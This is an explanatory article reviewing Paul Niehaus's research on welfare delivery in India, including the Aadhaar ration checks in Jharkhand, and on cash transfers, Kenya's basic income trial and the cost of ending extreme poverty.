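Employers hired more people even though labour had become more expensive. Niehaus and his co-authors explain this by arguing that landowners had been holding wages down. When a few landowners do most of the hiring in a village, each can keep pay low by employing fewer people than would be profitable in a competitive market. Once workers have a decent alternative, hiring fewer of them no longer keeps pay so low, and landowners may do better by hiring more at the higher wage. Three results fit this explanation: workers became less willing to accept low wages, the returns to land fell, and employment rose more where fewer people owned most of the land. The number of businesses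 outside farming also grew, perhaps because better-paid workers had more to spend.

An evaluation of the scheme's payments alone would have missed most of the benefit. But the study measures the effect of improving an existing scheme, so it provides less evidence on whether a country should start one. In a review of the wider research on the scheme, Sukhtankar calls its net benefit to income and welfare contentious and notes that older children's education seems to have suffered.

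### Stricter identity checks in Jharkhand

The three economists found a much less favourable result in Jharkhand. The reform there was to the Public Distribution System, which provides some 800 million Indians with subsidised grain through local ration dealers.

Jharkhand first required households to link their ration cards to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and to scan a fingerprint whenever they collected grain. The researchers randomised the order in which 132 subdistricts introduced the checks. Leakage didn't fall, because the state sent each dealer the full amount of grain whether or not people collected it. Some households that had not linked their cards lost their rations, and others had to make extra trips to the shop.

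In July 2017 the state began using the fingerprint records to work out how much grain each dealer should have left over, and sent that much less, a policy it called "reconciliation". Some dealers had up to 11 months of unclaimed grain on their records but had already sold it or let it spoil. They passed part of the shortage on to their customers. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, report that households bore 34% of the cut in the first month and 49% over four months, after which the state suspended the policy.

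*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025; first published online in 2023) concludes that corruption fell but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point. In *Money for nothing*, Niehaus says either result alone would have been valid research, but he thinks publishing only one would have been "ethically problematic" because it would have served either the government or its critics.

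Those critics include Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi, who had done their own fieldwork in Jharkhand. Their 2020 article, also titled *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, describes the episode as "pain without gain". At most 3% of ration cards were fake, so there was little identity fraud to prevent. Dealers commonly stole by handing over less grain than they owed, which fingerprint checks do not prevent. The state also cancelled large numbers of unlinked cards as fakes, although the researchers' own data showed that most belonged to real households. One cancelled card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died that September after prolonged hunger.

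Drèze and his co-authors also explain how reconciliation could hurt people even when a dealer wasn't stealing from them. A dealer might once have given rice to a widow whose worn fingerprints the machine couldn't read, since it cost him nothing. Under reconciliation, the state assumes he still has that rice and deducts it from his next delivery. They doubt that the policy had a lasting effect on corruption, because the state was mostly recovering grain that had gone missing earlier. They also accuse the researchers of giving the public the impression that the randomised trial had found a fall in leakage, when that result came from comparing the months before and after reconciliation.

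Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar accepted that they should have made this distinction clear, but defended the result. Deliveries and leakage fell abruptly when reconciliation began, and nothing similar happened with sugar, salt or kerosene, which the policy didn't cover. The fall was also larger in the subdistricts that the lottery had chosen to get the machines first. Even before reconciliation began, dealers there expected the bribe for a ration licence to be 72% lower, presumably because they expected to steal less. The researchers also estimated that the policy would have reduced leakage without significant harm to households if every dealer had started with a clean slate.

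This is good evidence that leakage fell for a while, but four months is too short to show that it would have stayed down. Jharkhand didn't try the clean-slate policy, so its effects are estimates. The state reintroduced reconciliation in August 2018, after the study had ended.

Niehaus and his co-authors think the results differed between the two states because the governments had different goals. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, so it paid people who had no card or whose fingerprints didn't scan, even though this left some fake beneficiaries on the rolls. Money that would have been stolen went to workers instead. Jharkhand mainly wanted to save money, and in practice it offered no such fallback. The researchers found no sign that Aadhaar checks did more harm where internet connections were worse, although critics often blame the connection the checks need.

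The fallback is a convincing reason why fewer people lost out in Andhra Pradesh, but two states can't settle the question, especially when one programme paid cash wages and the other supplied grain through dealers. In a later review, *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (2022), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend offline fallbacks and continuous checks on whether people are getting their benefits. They also cite a 2019 survey in which 1.5% of people had lost rations because of Aadhaar problems and 3.2% for other reasons, so removing the fingerprint scanners would not end exclusion. Identity checks were still causing problems in May 2025, when migrant workers from Jharkhand feared losing their rations over a newer electronic verification requirement, according to IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion*.

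### Cash for mothers

The three economists have also suggested letting households choose between subsidised grain and its value in cash. With Jeffrey Weaver, they tested a cash programme in Jharkhand that aimed to reduce child malnutrition. The trial covered 960 anganwadi centres, which provide childcare and nutrition services in villages, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers to Pregnant Women and Lactating Mothers*. Randomly selected mothers received money for the first two years of their child's life. The transfers were unconditional, although the government presented them as intended for a particular purpose.

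In *Maternal Cash Transfers for Gender Equity and Child Development*, Weaver, Sukhtankar and colleagues found that mothers and children consumed 9.6–15.5% more calories and ate a more varied diet. The gap in food consumption between men and women narrowed, and children's functional development improved. Their body measurements did not improve on average, but may have in places with better sanitation.

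South First's *Cash transfers to mothers boost nutrition and child care* reports that families spent about 41% of each rupee on food. The programme therefore looks expensive if one compares its total cost only with the gain in children's body measurements. Niehaus objects that this comparison treats everything else the families bought, including food for adults, as worthless.

He is right that the rest of the money has some value. But a government that wants to improve children's growth still needs to know whether cash is a good way to do it, and the evidence is mixed. If the hint about sanitation is correct, some places may need cleaner surroundings as well as more food.

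## Research on cash transfers, basic income and the cost of ending poverty

GiveDirectly's first trial left it unclear how transfers affect recipients' neighbours. Niehaus later worked on a much larger trial designed to find out.

### A cash injection in western Kenya

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), which Niehaus wrote with Egger, Haushofer and two others, reports the results of a GiveDirectly program in western Kenya and won the Frisch Medal. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households in Siaya County. Only households with thatched roofs qualified, about a third of the total. Even so, in the 12 months when transfers peaked, the chosen villages received more than 15% of their yearly GDP.

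Comparing villages with and without transfers would give the wrong answer if money spread from one to the other. This could easily happen in Siaya, where the average household has seven other villages within two kilometres. The researchers therefore randomised at two levels. They sorted the 653 villages into 68 local groups and randomly assigned 33 groups to "high saturation" and 35 to "low saturation". They then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in each high-saturation group and one-third in each low-saturation group to receive money. This randomised both whether a village received cash and how much arrived nearby.

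About a year and a half after the payments began, recipient households were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme, and so were households that received nothing. The non-recipients hadn't borrowed to do it, and their neighbours hadn't given them much. Their yearly income had risen by $225 (adjusted for local prices), mostly from wages, because local businesses were selling more and paying more for labour. Most of these gains went to households that had been too well off to qualify.

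The team collected more than 320,000 price quotes for 70 products and found that prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Even in the month when the most money arrived near a market, the estimated rise was below 1%.

### The multiplier

The transfer multiplier is the increase in local economic output for each dollar transferred into an area. Egger and colleagues added up the extra output over 29 months and divided it by the amount transferred. They got 2.58 when they measured output by what households and businesses spent, and 2.47 when they measured it by what households and businesses earned.

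A dollar can add more than a dollar to output because people spend it more than once. Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months, and roughly four-fifths of local spending paid for things produced in the area. About 76 cents of each dollar therefore became income for somebody nearby. If that person spends in the same way, another 58 cents becomes local income, then 44 cents, and so on:

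0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2.

This works only if businesses can produce more when customers turn up. Otherwise, the extra spending just pushes up prices. Egger and colleagues suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that Siaya's businesses had a lot of spare capacity. Most shops and workshops consist of one person, and the average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for customers can grind more grain without hiring anyone or buying a second mill.

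The multiplier may well be lower elsewhere. If only 50 cents of each dollar became local income, the same calculation would give exactly 1, so a town that buys most of its goods from outside should gain much less. Businesses that are already busy may raise prices instead of producing more. In the Philippines, another cash programme raised the price of protein-rich foods by 5–7%. The Kenyan money also came from outside donors and was less than 0.1% of national GDP. A government that taxed its own citizens to pay for transfers would reduce spending in one place to increase it in another, and a national programme could affect interest rates or the exchange rate.

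Even for Siaya, 2.5 is a rough estimate. Its standard error is 1.39, so a conventional 95% range would run from about zero to just over 5. The team also surveyed few households in the first months after the money arrived, when people probably spent the most. Leaving out the first three quarters lowers the two estimates to 2.07 and 1.44. Filling the gap with data from GiveDirectly's first trial raises the spending estimate to 3.14. The evidence that non-recipients in Siaya gained is much stronger than the evidence for any particular multiplier, though the other GiveDirectly studies that GiveWell reviewed found no such gain.

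Egger, Miguel and Walker, three of Niehaus's co-authors, later studied child deaths in the same trial with other colleagues but without him. They reported in 2025 that infant deaths had fallen by nearly half. GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimate drew on an early version of this work.

### The case for a basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular unconditional payment, enough for basic needs, to everyone in a community or country. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income in Kenya*, supporters variously want it to reduce poverty, reduce inequality or strengthen the safety net for workers in rapidly changing labour markets. Niehaus has said little publicly about automation or AI as an argument for a basic income.

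He and his co-authors instead start from the problem of deciding who should get help. In *Universal Basic Income*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) point out that applying for aid takes time and is sometimes humiliating, and that officials' mistakes often exclude the people who need it most. Poor countries have particular trouble identifying the right people, which is a reason to pay everyone, but they also have the least money to do so. A basic income would be easier to afford if it raised people's own earnings, so the researchers wanted to know whether it did.

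### The twelve-year trial

They randomly assigned 295 villages in Siaya and Bomet, another poor Kenyan county, to four groups. GiveDirectly began the payments in the first half of 2018.

| Group | Villages | People (approximate) | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | 5,000 | $22.50 a month for 12 years |
| Short-term | 80 | 8,800 | $22.50 a month for two years |
| Lump sum | 71 | 8,800 | $500, in two instalments |
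| Control | 100 | 11,000 | None |

The money belongs to the individual, so a woman who leaves her partner keeps her payments. The income is very basic, however. Children get nothing, and adults make up a little under half of the average village, so the payments come to about $11 a month per resident. *Early findings from the world’s largest UBI study* puts the extreme poverty line in Kenya at $33 a month per person.

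The main survey took place between October 2019 and January 2020, when adults in the three paid groups had received about the same amount. The long-term and short-term groups had even received it in the same monthly payments. Any difference between those two groups must therefore reflect chance or what people expected to receive later. These are the effects compared with the control villages. An asterisk marks a result that misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

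| Outcome | Long-term | Short-term | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses, including farms | +14% | +5%* | +20% |
| Business revenue minus costs | +52% | +27%* | +65% |
| Household income, excluding transfers | +20%* | +27%* | +51% |
| Total hours worked | +2%* | +4%* | +3%* |
| Depression score | −12% | −11% | −6% |

People did not work less overall. In the long-term villages they spent fewer hours on paid farm labour and more on running their own businesses, mainly small shops. Wages for hired workers rose. Spending on food increased in all three groups, and there was no sign that people drank more alcohol.

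Lump sums helped business at least as much as the long-term payments did, although the study had too few villages to show which was better. Some of the growth in the lump-sum villages may have come from newcomers, since the number of households there rose by 13%. The smaller improvement in depression is harder to explain. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who had already invested their money worried about having nothing to fall back on.

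### Savings clubs

The long-term group's results are surprising at first, because small monthly payments aren't much use for opening a shop. Many recipients told the researchers that they got around this with rotating savings clubs. If ten people each contribute $22.50 a month, a different member can take home $225 each month until everyone has had a turn. Nobody needs a bank account, and everyone except the last person gets the money sooner than they could have saved it alone.

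The control group paid an average of $274 a year into these clubs, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Members of households in the long-term group paid about $192 more, while the increase was only $22 in the short-term group and $44 in the lump-sum group.

Banerjee and colleagues use a simple model to explain the difference. Some people could run a profitable business if they made a large initial purchase, but they can't borrow the money for it. Someone who has just received a lump sum can buy what they need immediately. Someone with 12 years of payments ahead has reason to save for it, because there will be more money to put into the business afterwards. Someone with only two years of payments may stop receiving them soon after saving enough, so they may prefer to spend the money on food, schooling or things for the house.

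This is a plausible explanation, but the savings club figures are weak evidence for it. They come from a phone survey in late 2022 that asked about the previous three years. The short-term payments had stopped by mid-2020, so for most of that period the short-term group had no transfers to save. Long-term recipients may still have paid for their businesses through the clubs, but the comparison can't show that the promise of future payments made people save more.

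Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) found in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses during the pandemic, which coincided with the lean season in farming. The payments still modestly reduced hunger, sickness and depression.

The long-term payments are due to continue until 2030, by which time they will have cost about $3,240 per adult, more than six times the lump sum. Later surveys can show whether long-term recipients end up better off because they could wait for a good opportunity, or whether a single payment was enough to bring the other villages lasting gains. They can also show whether a guaranteed income makes living standards steadier from year to year, which may matter as much to a poor family as their average level. The trial can't show what would happen if Kenyans had to pay for the programme through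 taxes.

### The cheapest way to end extreme poverty

Niehaus has also tried to estimate the cost of ending extreme poverty worldwide. The usual starting point is the poverty gap, the total needed to lift every poor person exactly to the poverty line, which was 0.08% of world GDP in 2023. Ending poverty for that amount would require knowing each person's shortfall, which nobody does. Household surveys typically cover at most one person in 10,000, and people would have a reason to understate their spending if payments depended on what they reported.

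With Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock, Leo Selker and Stefan Wager, Niehaus asks how cheaply a government could do the job using only things it can check, such as family size, housing materials and location. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) is the latest version of their paper. Let *X* be a household's observable traits, *Y* its daily consumption per person, *c* the poverty line and *B* the average budget per person. The government chooses a payment *t*(*X*) for each set of traits, which can be zero but not negative, to minimise

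E[(*c* − *Y* − *t*(*X*))₊], subject to E[*t*(*X*)] ≤ *B*.

E means the average across the population, and the small plus sign sets the shortfall to zero for anyone above the line. The researchers then look for the smallest budget that brings the poverty rate down to 1%.

A made-up village shows why this costs more than the poverty gap. The poverty line is $2 a day, and each household has one person. Ten households have thatched roofs, five of them living on $1 a day and five on $1.80. Ten have metal roofs, nine living on $3 and one on $1.50. The poverty gap is $6.50 a day, but the government can see only roofs, not incomes.

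The government should start with the thatched households. Giving each one 20 cents costs $2 and closes $2 of the gap, because all ten are poor. Giving each another 80 cents costs $8 but closes only $4, because half of them have already reached the line. The government has now spent $10, and the only household still poor has a metal roof. To reach it, the government has to give 50 cents to each of the ten metal-roofed households, spending $5 to close a gap of 50 cents. Ending poverty completely therefore costs $15 a day, more than twice the gap but much less than the $40 needed to give everyone $2. The expense of reaching the last poor household is also why the researchers aim for 1% and not zero.

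They minimise the gap rather than the number of poor people because minimising the number can favour the least poor. A government that knew everyone's income could cut the village's poverty rate most cheaply by giving 20 cents to each person on $1.80 and nothing to those on $1. In the real data, however, minimising the gap reduced the poverty rate at least as cheaply as targeting the rate directly.

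For the real calculation, the team used between 40 and 420 traits per country. They trained neural networks on 60% of each survey to predict the range of living standards among households with similar traits, then tested the resulting payments on the other 40%. They left out ethnicity, religion, caste and traits that are hard to verify, such as income.

### What it would cost

The estimate has changed as the team added countries. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) started with 19 in an October draft, and Sahoo and colleagues had 23 in the December working paper, which starts from a poverty rate of 12%. All three versions use the $2.15 poverty line and the 1% target:

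| Version | Countries | Share of the world's extreme poor | Cost per year | Cost relative to poverty gap reduction | Share of UBI's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 19 | 43% | $149 billion | 5.4 times | 21% |
| December 2025 | 23 | 50% | $170 billion | 5.5 times | 19% |
| September 2026 | 34 | 76% | $211 billion | 4.0 times | 19% |

Estimates of the cost extrapolated to the whole world have stayed close to 0.3% of world GDP. The latest is $304 billion a year, or 0.28%. For comparison, rich countries' foreign aid came to 0.21% of world GDP in 2023.

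How UBI compares with targeted payments varies a lot between countries. Where few people are poor, most of the money from a universal payment goes to people who don't need it. In some of the poorest countries, a universal payment just large enough to reach the 1% target costs little more than the targeted one, because most people there need help. This supports something close to a basic income in those countries.

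Simpler programmes cost more. Giving every eligible person in a country the same amount adds 39% to the cost, and setting payments only by region and by whether people live in a town or the countryside adds 45%. In Togo, using satellite images instead of household traits adds 18%. The World Bank's newer $3 poverty line raises the cost for the 34 countries to $347 billion, mostly because the goal is more ambitious.

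### How far to trust the estimate

The team gives a 95% range of $207 billion to $215 billion for the 34 countries, but this covers only random variation in which households were in the test samples. Other sources of error are probably larger. Some surveys are old, such as Sudan's from 2009 and Yemen's from 2014. Families also move in and out of poverty, so a government would need regular surveys to keep payments accurate. Surveys tend to miss refugees and displaced people, although *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that paying all of them a full basic income would raise the world total only from 0.28% to 0.32% of GDP.

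The extrapolation to other countries seems less worrying. In the sample, the cost relative to the poverty gap is higher where poverty is rarer, because poor people are harder to find. The team uses this relationship, which explains about two-thirds of the variation between countries, to predict costs elsewhere. The countries without data contain only about a quarter of the world's extreme poor. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line gives an estimate of 0.29% of GDP, and using a different set of poverty estimates gives 0.27%.

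Delivery is a bigger concern, because the $304 billion covers only the transfers. Niehaus and his co-authors expect the other costs to be modest, citing government programmes that spend $1–3 to register a household and up to about 3% of each transfer on payment fees. But many of those figures come from countries such as India, Pakistan and Brazil, which already have large payment systems. If delivery took 16% of the budget, as GiveWell estimates for GiveDirectly in Kenya and Malawi, the total would be about $360 billion.

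The calculation also assumes that all the money arrives. If 31% went missing, as happened in Andhra Pradesh's employment scheme without Smartcards, governments would have to send about $440 billion for $304 billion to reach people.

On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any growth the transfers cause. Dividing the cost by the Kenyan multiplier would be too optimistic, because the extra income may not go to people who are still poor. Niehaus co-authored a later analysis of the Siaya trial, which found that the transfers had somewhat larger effects on households that would otherwise have been a little less poor.

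Most of the poorest countries couldn't pay for this themselves. The transfers would cost an average of 16% of GDP in the 34 countries, more than twice the aid they received in 2023. That much foreign money could raise their exchange rates and make their exports less competitive, an effect the Siaya trial was too small to detect.

Rich countries could afford to end extreme poverty. In a 2026 survey that the researchers cite, 71% of people in nine rich countries supported giving 0.5% of GDP directly to people in poor countries, and 60% said they would donate 0.5% of their own income if everyone doing so would end extreme poverty. Respondents didn't have to give any money, though, and aid has fallen sharply since 2023.
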